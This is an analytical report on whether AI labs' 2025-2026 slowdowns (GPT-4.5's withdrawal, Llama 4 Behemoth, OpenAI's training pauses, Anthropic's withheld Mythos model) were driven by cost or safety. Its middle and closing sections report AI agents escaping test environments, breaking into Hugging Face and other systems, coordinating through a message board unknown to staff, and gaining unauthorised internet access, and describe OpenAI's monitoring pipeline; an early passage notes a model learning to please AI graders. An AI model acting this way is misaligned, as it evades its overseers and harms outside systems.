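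Labs might close the gap faster by training models on the judgements of AI reviewers. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations spotted many of the flaws that the human experts found, so they may be better at judging research than the agents are at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and Mowshowitz says Astra is already very good at producing what an AI grader likes. More training of this kind could produce papers that impress other models but not people.

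The newest models may be better at open-ended work than Opus 4.8. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 planned a business from a single prompt. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service for equipment sales reps and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The author calls the model "almost" as capable as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. This is one user's impression, and nobody yet knows whether the business would make money. The same model fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

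AI's skill at choosing experiments could strengthen the feedback loop much more once people no longer have to direct the research. Jaffe and Sherburn added their efficiency trend to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who had not counted the gains from choosing better experiments when they estimated AI's contribution. In the combined model, if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to researcher quality. If a third of the money still went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments accounted for more than about 30% of research spending.

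## GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth: large models held back by cost and performance

Besides growth models and benchmarks, we can look for falling returns in what labs do with models they have already paid for. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew its largest model, GPT-4.5, from developers, and Meta shelved its own, Llama 4 Behemoth. Neither company gave safety as a reason, so the two cases are examples of labs pulling back over cost or performance. The better explanation for these decisions is that OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to improve its models and Meta had trained a disappointing one, although critics took them as proof that AI progress was running out.

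### The supposed wall in pretraining

Until 2024, labs improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more data. They used scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to predict how much better a larger model would be. These formulas include diminishing returns, because each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. People who said that pretraining had "hit a wall" meant that even a huge increase in compute no longer produced the improvement the formulas predicted.

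In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged the debate soon afterwards and said that scaling laws "are not physical laws". A sceptical commentary in Fortune (2025) quotes both remarks as early signs that AI progress was hitting a wall.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) reviewed the evidence available that January on whether pretraining had hit a wall. Much of it came from press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expected more from their latest large training runs. Some researchers also thought labs were running out of text. But leading models used about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate put the world's stock at around 300 trillion. A shortage could explain the disappointing results only if most of the remaining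 text was much less useful. Caputo also noted that other reports disputed the wall and that frontier models were still improving by other means.

### What GPT-4.5's extra size bought

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". In a talk quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single computing cluster was big enough to train the model, so the company had to connect several.

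GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet* (2025), so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "giant" and "expensive" and said the company couldn't offer it to all paying users at once because it was "out of GPUs", according to Quartz.

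OpenAI later published these scores for GPT-4.5 and three cheaper models:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.1% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 48.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 46.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.2% | 38.0% | 49.3% | 54.6% |
| Instructions over a long conversation (MultiChallenge) | 27.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | 38.3% |
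| Hard instructions (OpenAI's internal test) | 29.2% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI already had, did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and clearly better at science and coding. In OpenAI's published comparisons, human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

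OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 with unusually cautious language for a flagship model. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", and OpenAI wrote in the accompanying technical paper that it was "not a frontier model". Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI deleted that line within hours for no clear reason.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, saw GPT-4.5 as confirmation that pure scaling had reached "a point of massively diminishing returns". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed. In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, he says that the model was roughly the next order of magnitude in scale and performed as OpenAI had projected from its earlier models. Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI did not publish the projections.

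In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested Chen's claim with public data, using the same kind of within-family comparison as Whitfill and colleagues. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). If the trend across these models is applied starting from GPT-4, a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute would score at or slightly below GPT-4.5's level.

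This is good evidence that scaling didn't suddenly stop working, but it doesn't show that extra compute helped as much as before. OpenAI credits GPT-4.5's gains partly to better model design and training methods. If two years of better methods produced some of those gains, the extra compute may have contributed less than the trend predicts.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it might not keep serving the model to developers in the long term, because it had to balance "supporting current capabilities with building future models".

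Less than seven weeks later, on 14 April, OpenAI announced that on 14 July it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the programming interface developers use to build products on its models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains that the new GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4.5 in many important areas and was much cheaper and faster. A spokesperson gave the same reason in TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, about 3% and 5% of GPT-4.5's prices.

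But GPT-4.5 was ahead of GPT-4.1 on three of the five tests in the table. OpenAI also acknowledged that users valued the model's writing, humour and nuance, and promised to bring these to later models. So OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 because its advantages over GPT-4.1 weren't worth the price.

By the definitions in the first section, this decision was cost-driven. If computing were free, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4.5 alongside GPT-4.1. Better safeguards would not have changed the decision, because OpenAI had already safety-tested and released the model. The company kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT for paying users until 27 June 2026, when it retired the model because few people used it, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

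These facts all come from OpenAI's own statements. The evidence on what happened to the freed chips is weaker. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a user jokingly paraphrases OpenAI executive Kevin Weil's explanation as "we need those GPUs back". The paraphrase does fit what the company wrote at launch.

### Meta's Behemoth

Behemoth was even more ambitious. It had 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token, according to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025). Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models that Meta did release, uses 17 billion. Behemoth would have needed roughly 17 times as much computing per token, so customers would have expected a large improvement.

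Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, before finishing it, and claimed that it outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Almost everything known about the delays comes from the press. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025) relays a New York Times story that cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* adds more from those sources and includes Meta's reply.

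| 2025 | What happened | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Meta releases two smaller models and says Behemoth is "still training" | Meta |
| By May | Meta puts off the release to June, then to "fall or later", as engineers struggle to improve the model substantially | Wall Street Journal |
| June | Meta sets up a superintelligence lab, and teams stop running new tests on Behemoth | New York Times, for the halt in testing |
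| July | Training has finished, but internal results were poor, and the lab's leaders discuss dropping Behemoth for a closed model | New York Times |
| July | Meta's position on open-source AI is "unchanged", and it hasn't released everything it has developed | Meta |

Meta never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth, and it never released the model. In *Llama 4*, Lockwood attributes this to poor performance, but that is a commentator's judgement. Meta neither confirmed nor denied the insiders' account in its public reply.

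That reply was also true in general. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists models that companies never release among the ordinary costs of research. Meta also used Behemoth to train the two smaller models, so it wasn't wasted. The case was unusual because Meta had advertised the model before deciding it wasn't good enough.

The reported reason for holding back Behemoth doesn't quite fit a cost-driven slowdown. If computing had been free, Meta could have tried again and might have found even a mediocre model worth offering, but its engineers still wouldn't have known what had gone wrong. If the insiders are right, Behemoth was mainly a failed product. None of these accounts supports a safety explanation.

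The clearest signs of failure were in staffing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replaced key executives, invested $14.3 billion in the start-up Scale AI and hired several researchers from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg considered external AI systems as Meta faces setbacks in AI race*. Meta also sped up its spending on computing. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis, which called Behemoth an "epic fail", reported that Meta was building multi-billion-dollar chip clusters in tents and would soon rival OpenAI in training compute. Meta would probably not have spent this much if it thought AI research had stopped producing gains.

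### A cheaper way to improve models

OpenAI's and Meta's rivals were gaining from reasoning models, but GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. When it launched, THE Journal noted that reasoning models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI itself beat it on several benchmarks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it in many areas despite being much smaller.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why labs changed how they spent their compute. Most labs had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

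Take a lab that has spent $200 million on pretraining, roughly Epoch AI's illustration for GPT-4.5. The table shows how much more it would have to pay for the same improvement by each route, depending on how much it already spends on post-training:

| Post-training budget | Extra cost of tripling post-training | Extra cost of tripling pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $4 million | $400 million |
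| $20 million | $40 million | $400 million |
| $200 million | $400 million | $400 million |

In the top row, post-training is a hundred times cheaper, so any sensible lab would choose it. Labs would have stopped building bigger models for a while even if the returns to pretraining had been exactly what the scaling laws predicted. A retreat from one method is therefore weak evidence that all returns are falling.

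Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would have taken too long, because post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI chose a smaller model instead, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor.

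Chips were also in short supply. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that pretraining GPT-5 at the scale of the old trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Another estimate in the article is that running finished models took 44% of the company's compute. Together, the two uses would have left about 6% for all the experiments OpenAI wanted to run.

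Although the training run was smaller, OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates based on press reports of the company's projections. The 80% increase suggests that returns were not collapsing everywhere, although a company can also spend more because progress has become harder. The better evidence is that cheaper models kept overtaking GPT-4.5.

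The sceptics' best example may be xAI's Grok 4. Transformer describes it as pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, but not markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University says in the article that xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result". This suggests that scaling up without good methods is inefficient. To show that scale had stopped helping, someone would have to compare Grok 4 with a smaller model that xAI had trained in the same way.

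### Pretraining's return in 2026

The advantage of post-training was bound to shrink as labs spent more on it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would take a lab from the top row of the table to the bottom in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that this growth could not last much more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, likewise wrote that pretraining was "waiting for reasoning to catch up".

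OpenAI returned to pretraining with GPT-5.5, launched in April 2026 and described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Outside analysts suspect that larger pretraining also contributed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced the same month. Neither case proves that labs have resumed the old trend toward larger pretraining runs, since a new base model need not be bigger than GPT-4.5 and labs rarely disclose training compute. But labs would not pay to pretrain new models if pretraining no longer produced gains.

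Cost may not explain the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved them only through post-training. It adds that OpenAI has since "fixed their pretraining problems". Chen had dismissed reports of unusual difficulties with GPT-4.5, saying OpenAI often stops and restarts training runs. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI kept its old base model partly because it had trouble making a better one, a reason it did not give when it publicly cited cost and speed.

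## OpenAI's training pause of summer 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 in 2025 because cheaper models did most of the same work. In summer 2026, it paused some reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks and postponed its largest planned RL run, this time saying that it needed better safeguards for what its models could now do. The timing and OpenAI's own figures on chip use support that explanation for the restrictions on one model, Astra. The reason for postponing the largest run is harder to check, and OpenAI's money troubles could also have made it want to wait.

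### From the break-in to the restart

The pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. While OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in July, some of them escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents had worked together for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. There had been a warning by 4 July, when the agents' activity had, according to OpenAI, caused an outage in an internal software store. The security team rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and the hacking tests resumed.

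Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model as the models involved, and says OpenAI's training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. This helps explain why OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) in particular, since RL makes an agent more likely to break a rule again if breaking it improved the agent's score.

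| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shuts down the service that runs code during training, after finding that agents have compromised its research computers |
| Probably late July to early August | Pauses RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announces that Astra may have critical hacking ability, and stops Astra work that lacks new security controls |
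| 18 August | Announces the two-week pause and says its largest planned RL run is still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large RL run |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra's hacking ability is critical |
| 3 September | Launches GPT-6 Astra for selected organisations |

OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week pause. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that the company would not tell The Guardian when the slowdown began. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause straight after the Hugging Face incident, so the pause had probably ended by 7 August. If so, Astra's test results can't have caused the pause, although Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) lists them as one of the two events behind the decision. The results do explain the later restrictions on Astra,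 and perhaps why the largest run stayed on hold.

Those restrictions came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. In later tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

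Astra's release didn't depend on the postponed run, which was for future versions of the model. The Rundown AI reports that the wider rollout had begun by 8 September. GPT-5.6 had come out in July, so customers saw two big launches within about two months and might not have noticed a pause. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it hadn't announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay kept customers waiting.

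### Where the chips went

On 6 September, OpenAI published figures on the GPUs (AI chips) it had assigned to a set of reinforcement learning workloads. In the week after 7 August, the number assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI did not give Astra's share of the total, but these three numbers are enough to work it out. Call that share a. The other models then had 1 − a, and their gain equalled 85% of Astra's loss:

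0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives a share of about 25%. If OpenAI had been using 100 GPUs for this work before 7 August, they would have moved like this:

| | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

So a restriction that cut Astra's chips by more than half reduced the total by only about 2%. Rounding the 85% figure makes little difference. At 80%, Astra's share would be 27% and the total would fall by 3.2%. At 90%, its share would be 24% and the total would fall by 1.4%.

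The 20 July shutdown, by contrast, caused a "sharp decline" in RL training compute while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new restrictions, according to OpenAI, which gives no percentage. Many kinds of training relied on the service that OpenAI had shut down, so researchers couldn't avoid the problem by switching to another model, as they could in August, when the new rules applied mainly to Astra.

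OpenAI measured the August changes against a level that the earlier restrictions had already lowered, so the flat total in August doesn't mean that training had recovered from July. For example, if the July shutdown had halved the total from 100 to 50, the August restrictions would have left it at about 49. Astra's quarter share also comes from this disrupted period, so its normal share could have been quite different.

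The pattern suggests that OpenAI still had plenty of uses for its chips. If RL had stopped producing worthwhile gains, the company would have had little reason to run more of it on other models instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says that "the compute moved rather than stopped". The restriction may still have slowed research, because an experiment on an older model can be a poor substitute for one on Astra.

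The figures don't show that OpenAI could afford everything it wanted to do. A company saves very little by idling chips it has already paid for, so it would keep them busy with smaller runs even if it couldn't afford a much larger one. The data also cover only the RL workloads OpenAI chose to analyse, and leave out pretraining and the chips that serve customers.

Some of the work that stopped in August was probably safety work. From 20 July to 6 August, most Astra-class RL, measured by GPU use, was meant to test the new safety and security measures. If these tests still made up more than half of the work just before the restriction, stopping everything else would have cut Astra's GPUs by less than 50%, but the actual cut was 59%. OpenAI said it was moving safety work into the secure environments first, so perhaps some of the tests had finished.

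All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and no outsider has checked them. They make OpenAI's slowdown look smaller, which is a reason to think the company didn't choose them to exaggerate its sacrifice. But they also suit its argument that debates about slowing AI should consider where restricted compute goes next.

### Why the largest run waited

OpenAI has published no chip figures for the training run it kept on hold longest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first wanted to use smaller runs to see how its models behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the run once the new safety and security requirements were in place. The hold lasted 39 days if it began with the shutdown on 20 July, and less if it began later.

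Much of the delay came from security engineering. OpenAI strengthened the barriers around programs that run model-written code and cut riskier work off from the internet. It then had to decide, one workload at a time, what could safely resume. The company says this caused "great cost and delays". More money for engineers and spare machines might have shortened the wait, but free computing would not have made the old environment safe. By OpenAI's account, then, it slowed mainly for safety.

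OpenAI's rules support that account for Astra. According to Forlini, the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, years before it could have foreseen its disappointing spring of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told the White House it planned to delay the model, which would have made the problem more awkward to ignore later. The rule is weaker evidence about the July pause, which probably came before anyone at OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical.

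OpenAI has not said how big the run was, what it would cost or when it was supposed to start. If it was due to start in late August anyway, the hold barely delayed it. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle this, since it called the run "planned" on 18 August but said on 1 September that it had "restarted" it. The company also hasn't published the evidence of alignment it was waiting for, so outsiders can't judge whether it went ahead because the results were good enough or because it didn't want to wait any longer.

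OpenAI may also have had technical reasons to wait. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining. A lab unhappy with its base model might prefer to improve it before spending heavily on RL. No evidence connects that problem to this run, but a delay for that reason would look the same from outside.

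OpenAI also had to think about keeping its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks the company legitimately tried to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety people who had recently left, including the head of safety systems. A pause to keep worried researchers is partly self-interested, but it would still end when the safeguards improved enough to satisfy them.

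### Monitoring and the compute moved to safety

Some of the new safeguards permanently raise the cost of training. OpenAI's monitoring system starts with detectors that use little compute and inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

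OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The increase is much less than 20% of the company's total compute. When OpenAI announced the figure, the monitoring system covered RL training and evaluations that use tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. If monitored inference makes up half the cost of a training run, monitoring makes the run 10% more expensive.

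The cost of monitoring could lead OpenAI to cut back on some experiments, but it doesn't easily explain why the company put its largest run on hold, because OpenAI would have to pay that cost whenever the run took place. Constantin reports that the company won't charge customers for the monitoring.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the company moved to safety work. According to The Deep View, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, but he didn't say what share. The allocation data allow a rough guess for the RL work they cover. Astra had a quarter of the GPUs in those data. If more than half of that quarter was still being used to test safeguards just before 7 August, the tests took more than an eighth of the GPUs covered. Safety work on other models would add to this.

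OpenAI's record is a reason to want an exact number. In 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team got far less.

### The case that money was the reason

OpenAI had been under financial pressure since the spring. It had missed several monthly sales targets, and some people at the company worried about how it would pay for its computing infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* adds that OpenAI had signed computing deals that assumed hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 and had filed confidentially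 in June to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's second-quarter results came out just as it announced the pause. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported on 19 August that quarterly sales growth had slowed to 18% while losses had deepened. By then, Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than 50% higher than OpenAI's. A company in this position might prefer investors to think it was pausing out of caution, since a pause of that kind can end in a few weeks, while a weak business may take longer to recover.

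The next quarter, which included the pause, went much better. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, gives the adjusted margins and losses that OpenAI showed investors, which together imply the second-quarter revenue in this table:

| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 18% | Nearly 50% |
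| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The recovery had started before the large run resumed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes an August Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that it had tripled over the whole year to more than $40 billion. So OpenAI was growing very fast by ordinary standards when it paused the run, though more slowly than its spending plans required.

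The better sales don't rule out a financial motive. OpenAI was still losing more than it earned, and if money had caused the hold, rising revenue could also have ended it. But the August restrictions can hardly have cut OpenAI's computing bill, because they left almost as many chips on RL as before. A pause in training future models also couldn't explain poor sales in a quarter that had already ended.

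The July shutdown could have saved more, because it freed a large number of chips and OpenAI hasn't said what happened to them. Some may have served customers, who were starting to use GPT-5.6 in large numbers. Compute was scarce by September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it needed the capacity for existing ones. But OpenAI had restarted the large run two weeks earlier. If it had paused the run to leave more chips for customers, it would probably have waited until the shortage eased.

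OpenAI's plans for new hardware are also evidence that it isn't retreating from large training runs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that there are plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, and the plans may not be carried out. Still, OpenAI would be unlikely to prepare for a run on four times as many chips if it had decided large runs weren't worth the money.

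Money is a more convincing explanation than safety for OpenAI's delay in going public. In late September Altman said the company wouldn't rush to list its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). But The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026) reported in June that the company was already leaning towards waiting until 2027, after its bankers warned about volatile technology shares. OpenAI has since cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Both motives may be genuine, but Altman's public explanation left out the financial one, which is a good reason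 not to rely on the company's word alone about the training pause.

### A second halt in September

OpenAI soon had to stop training again, after an internal research model exploited a configuration error in September and briefly gained limited access to the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed RL and internal use on 1 October with internet access blocked for frontier training. Singh dates the incident to 2 September, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the halt lasted 11 days, which means it began around 20 September. Either one of the dates is wrong or OpenAI took more than two weeks to respond.

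This halt is harder to attribute to cost. It came near the end of OpenAI's best quarter so far, just after a major launch, and again followed a specific security failure. It also interrupted internal use of the best models, which probably slowed OpenAI's own research.

There is some outside evidence that the security problems were real. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI decided it was safe to resume training, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

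## Anthropic's withheld model and delayed training run

In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, and in the autumn it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Like OpenAI, it said it acted for safety. Lack of money is a weaker explanation here than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. A shortage of chips is harder to rule out, as is a wish to look responsible while going public.

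### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and immediately restricted access to it, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had equally good tools. The blogger eido-askayo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* that on 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The restriction could only delay attackers' access to such tools, because Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without similar safeguards.

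A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether Mythos was better in practice at finding them. Finding flaws helps defenders repair them, but the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack is more useful to attackers. Mythos' clearest improvement was in that ability, which supports the decision to restrict it.

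The restriction probably reduced Anthropic's commercial lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*). Amodei had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, and Anthropic would have needed some of those months for ordinary testing anyway. But Anthropic did lose ground soon afterwards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes a rough third quarter in which customers disliked several of its models, OpenAI's Astra impressed people and Anthropic's revenue grew "only" 45%.

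Serving costs could also have played a part. Outside analysts suspect that Mythos had a larger pretraining run, and larger models usually need more computing power per answer. Anthropic was also short of chips that spring. It signed the first of several large computing deals with SpaceX's AI business in May, the month before it launched Fable 5, so better safeguards and more computing power arrived at about the same time.

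Still, there is no documented evidence that cost or capacity delayed the release. A company that is only short of chips can limit demand by charging a very high price, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, without giving the model to power and water companies first. Demand may not have been overwhelming either. By August, Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users as cheaper tools thrived, according to the headline of an article Willison quoted.

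The US government imposed some of the limits on access to Anthropic's models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security without explaining the concern. An outsider who saw only that foreign customers had lost access could easily have mistaken this for caution on Anthropic's part, or for a way to save computing power.

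Withholding Mythos from the public did little to slow Anthropic's own research, because its staff could still use the model. The autumn training delay matters more for the feedback loop because it postpones the next model.

### Two accounts of the training delay

Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The company had submitted a confidential draft in June and published the full filing on 26 October. Amodei described the delay again on 30 November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

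NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and Tech Trenches both report the wording of the filing, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes the essay at length. The two accounts differ in their emphasis:

| | S-1, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Protecting the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft | "Primarily" protecting the weights and improving alignment |
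| Length | "More than a month" | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Cost to Anthropic | Safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue | "Very substantial" in a race where leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart |

The lengths are compatible, and both accounts almost certainly concern the same run. Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun. It didn't halt any pretraining, despite NDTV's headline.

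The reasons differ somewhat. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting the weights is a safety measure, but any company would also protect its most valuable trade secret. Alignment work has a less obvious commercial motive, and Amodei gave it as a reason only after the shares were on sale. Anthropic may have added the alignment work after October or left it out of a passage about theft.

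Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. He did not publish criteria for this judgment. He also wrote that no security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed known failures.

According to NDTV, the S-1 also disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems in four cases, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In response, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. These pauses attracted less attention than the postponed run, though they interrupted work already under way.

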